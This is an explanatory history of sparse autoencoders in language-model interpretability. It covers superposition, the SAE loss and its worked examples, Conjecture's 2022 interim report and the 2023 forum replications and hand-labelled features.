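# How sparse autoencoders for interpretability went from forum reports to conference papers

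## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a list that may contain thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal citations. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal parts of a trained network to work out how it computes its answers. Researchers first tried SAEs on a language model for this purpose in late 2022 and described the work in an unfinished report on an internet forum. By 2024, work on the method had appeared at a major conference, and large AI laboratories were applying it to their own models.

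### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers a network computes while processing a text are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A list of $n$ numbers can also be seen as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space, and research on SAEs nearly always treats activations this way.

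SAE researchers began with two places in the transformer. One is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of a token's original embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds the output of its computation back in. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's.

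The other place is inside the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one token at a time. An MLP layer maps the stream onto a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and maps the result back. The simplest function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons in 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all their outputs have to pass through the stream to reach later layers.

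Single MLP neurons are natural candidates for having a meaning, because the nonlinear function acts on them one by one. The residual stream has no special axes. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything in particular.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

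Some neurons have clear meanings. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has neurons that respond to curves. But it also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to only one thing monosemantic. If most neurons are polysemantic, researchers can learn little from a list of the active ones about what the model is representing.

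In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, set out an explanation. It starts from the idea that networks represent features, meaning concepts or properties of the input, as directions in activation space. The best-known evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Defining a feature is harder. "Cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but it is difficult to say why. Requiring that people understand the property would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. The paper's working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which it describes as slightly circular.

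An $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore give each of far more than $n$ features its own direction. These features would interfere with one another, because when one is active, a reading along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all inputs, overlapping features seldom appear together and the interference does little harm. The superposition hypothesis is that real networks represent more features than they have dimensions in this way, despite the interference.

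To test whether a network would do so at all, Elhage and colleagues built one whose true features they knew. They generated vectors $x$ of artificial features, each equal to zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Training minimised the squared error, with some features weighted as more important than others. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU always kept only as many features as it had dimensions. The ReLU lets the network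 keep more because, together with a slightly negative bias $b$, it can set small amounts of interference to zero.

This is an existence proof on synthetic data, and "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. The evidence from real networks was indirect. For instance, the toy model predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where one would expect rarer features.

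Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that rotating perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to several features, although no two features overlap. They therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. This definition is cleaner, but the feature directions in a trained model are unknown.

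### Three ways out

In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues were worried about superposition for safety reasons. They eventually wanted to be able to show that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive its users, and they thought a complete list of its features would be a large step towards that. In a network with one feature per neuron, a list of the neurons would be enough. For all other networks, they saw three possible ways to get a list of features.

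One approach was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations easily removed it but made the networks somewhat less accurate. In real language models they expected a large loss of accuracy, since very sparse features are the ones that pack well in superposition. Anthropic's researchers later gave up on this approach because removing superposition didn't stop neurons from being polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues report finding this in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

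They explain this with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. The argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Under squared error, the preference can disappear.

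Another approach was to leave the model unchanged and look for the directions after training. This technique, called dictionary learning or sparse coding, is much older than language models. Given many data vectors, it looks for a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. Its main advantage is that it cannot harm the model's performance. But nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the scale makes the search difficult. For a large model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer it describes.

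The last option was a hybrid that altered the model to reduce superposition, then applied dictionary learning to whatever remained. The group suspected that a small reduction would barely hurt performance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a cheap form of dictionary learning. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, taken from the residual stream or from the neurons of an MLP layer. The SAE has one hidden layer of $m$ units, usually with $m$ several times larger than $n$. Its encoder computes

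$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of biases. Each entry $f_i$ is zero or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

A hidden unit together with its direction $d_i$ is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the language model in fact represents. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations,

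$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent activations and pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. The loss does not encourage sparsity if $\lambda$ is zero. If $\lambda$ is very high, the loss is lowest when all the activations are zero.

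The details of the autoencoder vary between papers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the same vectors for the encoder and decoder, so $d_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder vectors differ, add a bias to the decoder, and subtract that bias from $x$ before encoding.

The directions $d_i$ need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise, training could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero without making the $f_i$ any sparser.

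Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents with nonzero activation per token. An L0 of 20 means that the SAE describes a typical activation with 20 directions. L0 is closer than L1 to the quantity researchers want to minimise, but each latent's contribution to it jumps from 0 to 1 when the latent switches on, so gradient descent, which needs a slope, cannot minimise it directly. The L1 penalty is a smoother substitute, but it also pulls the activations of useful latents below their proper size.

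A small example shows the penalty at work. Take three unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. The three vectors sum to zero. Now suppose the model's activation is $2a$. Adding $a + b + c$ changes nothing, so

$$2a = 3a + b + c .$$

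Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction errors are both zero. Their L1 penalties are 2 and $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, so the first has the lower loss. It also has the lower L0 (1 against 3). A simple encoder can find the first description if the rows of $W$ are $a$, $b$ and $c$ and there is no bias. Unit vectors at 120 degrees have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so the input $2a$ gives the values 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

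The penalty builds in an assumption that few features are active at once. In the same triangle, if the model had been representing all three features, at strengths 3, 1 and 1, the SAE would still return $2a$, and the mistake could not be detected from the activation. When the assumption fails, even the right latents can have the wrong values. For the activation $2a + 2b$, the simple encoder above returns 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 2.

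Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary learning algorithms but preferred the SAE for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activation vectors), and it is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger method might find structure that the language model cannot use.

### Where researchers published

Work on SAEs appeared in several kinds of venue, which check work in different ways. LessWrong is a public discussion site whose community, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*, is "dedicated to improving our reasoning and decision-making". AI safety is one of its main subjects. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a sister site for people who work on AI alignment. Only its members can post there without prior approval. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, and its members can promote LessWrong posts to it. Neither site has referees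 review members' posts before publication. Readers check posts afterwards through comments and votes, and sometimes by rerunning the experiment. This checking can be fast and expert, but it doesn't always happen.

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own papers on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread, where no outside editor can reject them. For its larger papers, the team has invited outside researchers to comment and has published their replies below the text. In the comments on *Toy Models*, researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each report reproducing some of the main results. DeepMind's Tom McGrath also solves the smallest case exactly and finds an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. Few journal referees do this much, but Elhage and colleagues chose whom to ask. The Thread also carries short monthly notes with a much lower standard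 of proof. At the start of its *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

arXiv is a public server for preprints, papers that authors release before or without peer review. Its moderators check that a submission is a scholarly work in a suitable subject category. They do not referee its claims. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference. Reviewers do read the submissions, but usually quickly and with a lenient bar, since workshops exist partly to air unfinished work, and authors can often submit the same work to a full conference later.

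In machine learning, the main conferences have the standing that journals have in other sciences. At one of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), several anonymous referees score each submission and write reports without knowing the authors' names. The authors reply and may revise the paper, and a senior reviewer, called the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. The reports, replies and decision are public, so anyone can see what the referees objected to and what the authors changed in response. Referees judge the argument and the reported evidence but rarely rerun the experiments.

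## The first interim report, December 2022 to April 2023

On 13 December 2022, three months after Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report on LessWrong, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They had tried dictionary learning on artificial data and on a language model. The results were clear for the artificial data but unclear for the language model, and they published before they understood why the two differed.

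They published quickly, mainly so that other researchers would know a very simple method could work and could start extracting features themselves. They also hoped for early criticism. Conjecture favoured quick, rough publication at the time. To save effort, they left out their code, which was proprietary, so other people had to rebuild the experiment before anyone could share an open version, as *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* did in June 2023.

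The news was that such a simple method worked. Dictionary learning algorithms are often elaborate, and it wasn't obvious that a network with one hidden layer would be enough. The Conjecture team thought an SAE might well reconstruct its inputs accurately while learning the wrong directions. They knew of some theory suggesting the method could work, including a textbook proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover combinations of true features, but they were still slightly surprised when the SAE found the right directions.

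### Toy data with known features

To be able to check the SAE's answer, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They built the data as follows:

1. They drew 512 directions at random in a 256-dimensional space. These were the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions.
2. For each data vector they switched on a small random subset of the features, five on average.
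3. They gave each active feature a random strength and added up the results.

In the second step, the team used a coin flip for each of the 512 features to decide whether it was active. They chose the probabilities to resemble real data, where some concepts are more common than others and some tend to occur together. They sampled 512 correlated numbers from a normal distribution and converted each to a value between 0 and 1, according to where it fell in that distribution. They then multiplied these values by a factor that shrank exponentially from the first feature to the last, so that early features were common and late ones rare. Finally, they rescaled the values to keep the average at five active features and used them as the probabilities for the coin flips.

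A commenter pointed out, and the team agreed, that the recipe correlates only the probabilities of features being present. Once those probabilities are fixed, the presence of one feature gives no information about the presence of another. Features in language are often much more strongly correlated. For example, text about a particular dog breed is always about dogs.

The SAE had the basic design described in the previous section. The main difference was in the L1 penalty. The team averaged the latent activations where later work usually added them up, so the penalty for an SAE with $m$ latents was

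$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

### Measuring recovery

To compare the learned directions with the true ones, the team needed a score that ignored their order, since an SAE could find every feature and still list them differently. They used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each true feature, one finds the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, and then averages these best matches. With true directions $t_1, \dots, t_G$ and learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$,

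$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\;\max_{1 \le j \le m}\;\frac{t_g \cdot d_j}{\lVert t_g\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE has learned $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The best match for the first true feature is $(1, 0)$, with cosine similarity 1. The best match for the second is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with cosine similarity 0.8. The MMCS is the average of these two similarities, 0.9.

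Adding a third learned direction, $(-1, 0)$, which corresponds to no true feature, leaves the score at 0.9, because MMCS averages over the true features and counts only the best match for each. Averaging over the learned directions instead would give $(1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6$. MMCS therefore measures how many of the true features the SAE has found, and doesn't penalise it for useless or duplicate latents. The Conjecture team listed the metric's failure to detect duplicates as a weakness to fix. A high average can also hide features that the SAE missed altogether, so one group of commenters asked to see the full distribution of matches.

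An SAE that has learned nothing still scores above zero, because in 256 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 512 random ones has a cosine similarity of about 0.2.

### What worked on the toy data

With 512 latents for the 512 true features, the SAE recovered the features well when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. That range is wide enough that a researcher trying values a factor of two or three apart would be unlikely to miss it.

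The number of latents mattered even less, provided it was large enough. At a coefficient of 0.1, SAEs with between one and eight times as many latents as there were true features recovered nearly all of the features, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This suggested that, for a real model, researchers could err on the side of too many latents, though larger SAEs take more compute to train. However, MMCS can overrate oversized dictionaries because it ignores the extra latents.

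The two settings also interacted. Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, and the relationship was strikingly regular. In the comments, Charlie Steiner found this suspicious. Steiner reasoned that adding useless entries to a dictionary shouldn't change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless the team was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions. The team was doing this and had forgotten to mention it in the post. If five latents are active, their summed activation is the same in a dictionary of 512 as in one of 4,096, but dividing by the dictionary size $m$ makes the penalty eight times weaker in the larger one. To have the same effect there, $\lambda$ has to rise from 0.1 to 0.8. At least part of the interaction therefore came from how the team had written the loss. They corrected the text of the post and, at the time, defended the division as practical.

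The toy result shows that an SAE can find true features in superposition under favorable conditions. Only five of 512 features were active at a time, their directions were random, and each data vector was a weighted sum of them with no noise. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* later described less favorable conditions, in networks with two hidden dimensions where each feature was present about half the time and some features tended to exclude one another. SAEs trained on those networks learned combinations of features at every learning rate and penalty that the researchers tried. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is an attempt at large, realistic synthetic data.

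The Conjecture team also tried a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from a copy with random noise added. With the right amount of noise, it also recovered the true features, though usually slightly less well. The team dropped the idea because the right amount of noise was harder to find than the right L1 penalty.

### Three signs of success without the answers

MMCS with the true features is impossible to compute for a real model. Before moving to one, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for other measurements that would indicate the right penalty and dictionary size. They proposed three, expecting that if one gave misleading results on real data, the others might still work. They tested each on the toy data, where they could check it against the MMCS.

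The simplest method was to count dead neurons, meaning latents that have stopped activating on any input. For the toy data, the team counted a latent as dead if it had been silent for the last 500 batches of training. When a dictionary has more latents than there are true features, the surplus latents have nothing to represent, so the penalty tends to switch them off. Once a latent is always at zero, it receives no gradient and cannot recover. On the toy data, dead latents appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high, and almost never in dictionaries that were the right size or smaller. The largest dictionary with no dead latents had exactly 512 latents, and the highest penalty coefficient at which it had none was 0.177, well inside the range where recovery was best. One could therefore enlarge the dictionary until latents began to die, and stop there.

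Another sign, which they called loss stickiness, was a flat region in the loss. To look for it, they trained many SAEs with steadily higher sparsity penalties and tracked the reconstruction error and the sparsity term separately. On the toy data, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of penalties, then jumped. The sparsity term also had a flat range, then dropped to zero when no latents were active. Where the two flat ranges overlapped, the SAE had found the true features. A plausible explanation is that the true features are a stable solution, so the SAE keeps them under a somewhat stronger penalty. If the dictionary is too small, any extra sparsity worsens the reconstruction, so there is no flat region.

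This worked better for choosing the penalty than for choosing the dictionary size. To vary both at once, the team put the logarithms of the two losses on a common scale, added them, and looked for peaks on the resulting plot. Steiner called the plot "cursed", and the team admitted that it was hard to read.

The last sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. There are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way to be right, so two SAEs that have both found the true features should agree with each other. To measure this, the team computed the MMCS between two learned dictionaries, with the smaller one in the place of the true features. Suppose there are 512 true features:

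- Two dictionaries of 512 should both learn all of them and match almost perfectly.
- A dictionary of 512 should also match one of 1,024, because the larger one contains the same features and the score ignores its surplus latents.
- Dictionaries of 1,024 and 2,048 should agree less, because the surplus latents of the smaller one now count, and they have no good match.
- A dictionary of 256 should agree less with larger ones if it has merged features that often occur together into single latents.

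Agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak at the right size, and the team reported that it did on the toy data. The argument is weakest for dictionaries that are too small. As the team noted in passing, such a dictionary might instead learn only the 256 most common features, each correctly. All of its latents would then have perfect matches in any larger dictionary, so it would look like the right size.

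The team had not run any of the three tests on data with no features to find. One commenter suggested trying random points in a square, or a mixture of about a dozen bell-shaped clusters, to see whether the method would report features anyway. The team was also curious about this.

### A six-layer language model

To get real activations, the Conjecture team trained its own small transformer on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream of width 256. The team trained SAEs on the MLP neurons of each layer and discussed the second layer as roughly typical. All three signs looked different from those in the toy data, so the toy data was not a good imitation of real activations.

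| Sign | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appeared once the dictionary was larger than the number of true features | None, even with 102,400 latents |
| Loss | Flat region at the right penalty | Sharp drop at about 1,024 latents and a flat area near 32,000, but no clear peak |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | Peaked near the right size | Never above about 0.4 |

The low agreement was the most damaging result. A score of 0.4 is higher than unrelated random directions would reach, so the dictionaries had something in common. But SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer, were learning mostly different directions, which could not all be the model's true features. As with the toy data, the map showed a faint ridge of higher agreement. It ran towards the largest dictionaries, and the team could not tell whether it ended there.

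The drop in the loss at 1,024 latents may have had little to do with features. At the usual ratio of four neurons per stream dimension, the MLP layer had 1,024 neurons, and an SAE with fewer latents than neurons will have trouble reconstructing them all, whatever they represent. A commenter from Anthropic, where researchers were trying similar methods, reported that they also saw clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but had found none so far on real data.

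Sharkey, Braun and Millidge offered several explanations. The SAEs might have been too small, or might have needed more training even though their losses had nearly stopped falling. The toy data might also have been a poor model of real activations. It had only twice as many features as dimensions, where a real model might have far more. Its feature directions had negative as well as positive entries, although MLP activations are usually positive, and its correlations and differences in frequency might have been unrealistic. Real activations might also contain noise that no dictionary can explain, or a feature in a language model might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one. That last possibility is much more serious than the rest, because more training would not help if there were no fixed directions to recover.

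Commenters mostly questioned the toy data. Steiner thought twice as many features as dimensions was far too few, and others asked why the team hadn't first looked at how MLP activations are distributed. The same commenters wondered whether the language model had trained long enough to form clean features. In reply to another question, the team said it strongly suspected that the SAEs had too little training data.

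### Over 100,000 features, and the cost of finding them

On the toy data, latents began to die once they outnumbered the features. No latents died on the language model, so if the same rule held there, a layer in this model of width 256 represented more than 102,400 features, or over 400 for each dimension of the residual stream. That many features was conceivable, since a space of that width can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions and the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens. But the Conjecture team asked readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt", and said that noise might be keeping the latents alive.

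There are other reasons to doubt the inference. Training switches surplus latents off gradually, so an SAE that has not trained for long enough may still have live ones. The averaged penalty might also have kept them alive, because a given coefficient puts 1/200 as much pressure on each latent in a dictionary of 102,400 as in one of 512. The inference also depends on a rule learned from toy data, and the other two signs suggested that this data did not resemble the model.

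If the figure was roughly right, the method would be expensive. For a single layer, with 1,024 neurons and 102,400 latents, the encoder and decoder together have about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole language model. The training data for one layer came to about 15 million vectors, or 8 gigabytes. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge feared that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training those models had. This mattered to them because they wanted to interpret frontier models repeatedly during training.

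The researchers thought they could probably work out the features of small language models, "insofar as they exist", without a major research effort. They were much less sure that this would help with large ones. Their interim report ends by saying that building models without superposition, an approach Anthropic's researchers later gave up, looked "increasingly attractive".

### The April 2023 update

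The team had little time for the project after that. On 30 April 2023 they posted ten slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, on work they had done mainly in January and February. This time they trained SAEs on a tiny language model, using the 64 neurons of its third MLP layer. The model still had six layers, but its residual stream was only 16 wide. They also made the toy data harder by using 512 features in 64 dimensions, or eight features per dimension instead of two. The features' frequencies now followed a power law, which has a longer tail of rare features than exponential decay.

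The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge concluded that severely undertrained SAEs had caused the earlier mismatch. This is plausible, since SAEs are much easier to train thoroughly on a tiny model. But they had changed the model, the amount of superposition and the feature frequencies all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from training. They also dropped loss stickiness and relied on the other two signs.

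They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per dimension of the residual stream. The earlier estimate was more than 400 per dimension. The models were too different for the new estimate to refute the old one, but it did not support the idea that hundreds of features per dimension were normal.

The slides also showed for the first time what some of the latents responded to. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Others responded to Greek letters, to commas after numbers, to the 9 in dates such as 19xx, or to patients in a medical context. After labelling a subset, the team estimated that about 600 of the layer's latents were easy to label.

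The slides include what Sharkey and colleagues describe as a random sample of 31 latents, which gives a fair idea of how clean the dictionary was. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as possibly broken. Several more have labels that join unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im", or the months August and March and the word "section". Most of the rest concern only single words or punctuation marks, which is perhaps all one can expect from a model this small.

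Sharkey and colleagues assigned all of these labels by reading the texts that activated each latent most strongly. They had not yet done the same for the model's neurons, so they could not say whether the SAE's latents were any clearer. Their list of next steps included comparing the latents with neurons and random directions, automating the labelling, editing a model by silencing or swapping features, and tracing how features connect into circuits.

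### What Sharkey later regretted

After the two SAE papers of autumn 2023 appeared, Sharkey wrote in a comment for LessWrong's annual review of old posts that he was pleased with the interim report overall but had several technical regrets, which appear under Conjecture's report.

One mistake was dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which Sharkey now called "pretty silly". The division was meant to keep the penalty per latent constant as dictionaries grew. But if the number of true features is fixed, a larger dictionary needs more total pressure towards sparsity, and the division had made good settings needlessly hard to find. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith had identified the problem while working on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Steiner had nearly identified it in a comment a year earlier.

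Sharkey also found the language model results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that those SAEs had been undertrained, as already argued in the April update. The post's figure of 100,000 features came with warnings, but Sharkey had the impression that many people read too much into it. In hindsight, Sharkey thought it would have been better to leave out the number, or all of the language model results.

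The comment also raised the L1 penalty's tendency to pull useful activations below their proper size, and another user replied with a simple case. Suppose an SAE has one latent and has to reconstruct the number 2, with a loss equal to the squared error plus the size of its guess $x$:

$$(2 - x)^2 + x .$$

The loss is lowest at $x = 1.5$, so even the best possible SAE under this loss is off by a quarter. Apart from the penalty, Sharkey worried that the latents were probably too fine-grained, and that an SAE finds directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the ones the model uses in its computation. A list of latents also doesn't explain how they interact.

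## Replications and early results on the forums, June and July 2023

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, who posts as Logan Riggs, rebuilt Conjecture's toy-data experiment and posted their replication on 2 June 2023. They compared their plots with Conjecture's for the recovery of true features, the number of dead latents and the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the toy result, but Cunningham and Riggs Smith put their code on GitHub, where others could run and change it. They planned to try small transformers next, then larger models and automated interpretation, and by 17 July they had posted results on all of these.

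### An open project

The group talked in a channel on the Discord chat server of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, and repeatedly invited readers of its posts to join. Robert Huben began by rewriting Conjecture's report in plainer mathematical language, with help from Cunningham and Riggs Smith. Cunningham then gave Huben a set of trained SAEs, which Huben analysed in a separate post. Aidan Ewart also worked on the project. Lee Sharkey mentored the group, answering questions about the original experiments and commenting on drafts, and later co-authored its paper. Cunningham was also taking part in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

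In mid-June the group asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated interpretation, which cost roughly 20 cents a query. OpenAI eventually donated GPT-4 credits, and EleutherAI provided computing time. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues also thank the Long Term Future Fund for supporting Riggs Smith and Open Philanthropy for a grant to Huben.

People close to the project did most of the checking. LessWrong's index *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists no comments under either of the group's replications and only one each under the posts of 5 and 17 July.

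### Two kinds of latent

On 16 June, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, Cunningham and Riggs Smith moved on to a language model. Like Conjecture in April, they trained a tiny one themselves, with six layers, a residual stream 32 wide and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Its loss was 5.13, equivalent to a uniform guess among about 170 tokens. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the MLP neurons of layer 2.

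Huben confirmed with a diagram that larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger L1 coefficients only because the loss divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. Without that division, one coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

The more important finding was that the latents fell into two groups when each one's best match in a larger dictionary was examined separately, rather than averaged into a single MMCS. Some latents had an almost exact counterpart, with a similarity near 1, while others scored about 0.25 to 0.4, roughly what random directions would score. The MMCS doesn't show this split. If a fifth of the latents match perfectly and the rest score 0.3, the MMCS is 0.44, which looks like mediocre agreement across all the latents. Some of Conjecture's latents may also have matched almost exactly, despite its low scores in December.

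Conjecture's April slides had raised the hope that larger dictionaries would agree fully if trained for longer. Cunningham and Riggs Smith found that longer training increased the agreement, but so slowly that they couldn't tell whether the dictionaries would ever converge. They also checked whether each latent drew on only a few neurons, as some theories of superposition predict. Their index was 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 128 for one that weighted all the neurons equally. Random directions averaged 82 and the latents with good matches averaged 85, so the SAEs had not simply rediscovered individual neurons.

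Six days later, Huben (2023), in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, looked more closely at the poorly matched latents, using six SAEs from the same model with between 256 and 8,192 latents. The scores below 0.5 had nearly the same distribution as those of random dictionaries of the same sizes. A latent with a good match in one larger dictionary also tended to have one in another, so the split did not depend on a single comparison.

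Larger dictionaries contained more well-matched latents, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster. In the smallest dictionary, 249 of the 256 latents scored above 0.5. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, fewer than a quarter (at most about 1,000) were well matched. Huben thought the rest might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be real features that the larger dictionary had missed, but had no evidence favouring any of these explanations. Huben also did not test whether the well-matched latents meant anything.

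These numbers also weaken Conjecture's method for choosing a dictionary size, which relied on agreement peaking at the right one. Huben had noted in a footnote to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, posted on 16 June, that agreement in Conjecture's own toy data seemed to be highest at half the right size. Huben suspected that a small dictionary may learn only the most common features, a weakness Conjecture had mentioned in passing. The near-perfect matches of the 256-latent dictionary fit that guess. High agreement therefore can't show that a dictionary is large enough, though it may show that the latents are stable.

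### Reading latents by hand

The next posts used an existing public language model, EleutherAI's Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, six layers and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. On 5 July, Riggs Smith (2023), in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, reported on an SAE trained on the neurons of layer 2 and guessed that there were 8,000 to 16,000 features to learn.

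Much of the post examines one latent, chosen because it had an almost exact match in a second SAE. In the passages that activated it most, it responded to dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses them to mark formulas. Riggs Smith then tried to break this reading:

- Weaker activations might have had a different meaning, so Riggs Smith sampled passages from the whole range. Nearly all were still LaTeX, but one of the weakest was about a "$ 100 billion tariff".
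- Removing earlier mathematical text lowered the activation, and adding the word "sold" to an invented example made it collapse.
- Subtracting the latent's direction from the model's activations mainly changed its predictions for LaTeX tokens, though some became more likely and others less.
- The latent drew on somewhere between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on the threshold.

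This is good evidence about one latent. To guard against cherry-picking, Riggs Smith spent about two minutes on each of the 70 latents with the best matches. These were the most favourable sample available, and for the remaining 500 or more of the claimed 600, the evidence was mostly that two SAEs agreed. Most of the poorly matched latents that Riggs Smith tried to check were dead or nearly so, with fewer than ten activations in 500,000 tokens. But a later update to the post reported more meaningful poorly matched latents in SAEs trained on more data, so a poor match did not prove that a latent was useless.

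The logit lens gave no meaningful results for the dollar-sign latent or the ten best-matched latents. This technique multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens the direction promotes.

The method worked much better in the residual stream. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, posted within the next twelve days, Riggs Smith claimed to have found more than 3,000 features. Most stood for single words or pairs such as "not" and "'t". Others responded to German text, the question format of Stack Exchange, or the first token of a surname. In one example, removing a latent for titles in capitals lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely. The post began with a warning that Riggs Smith had not yet compared the results with any baseline.

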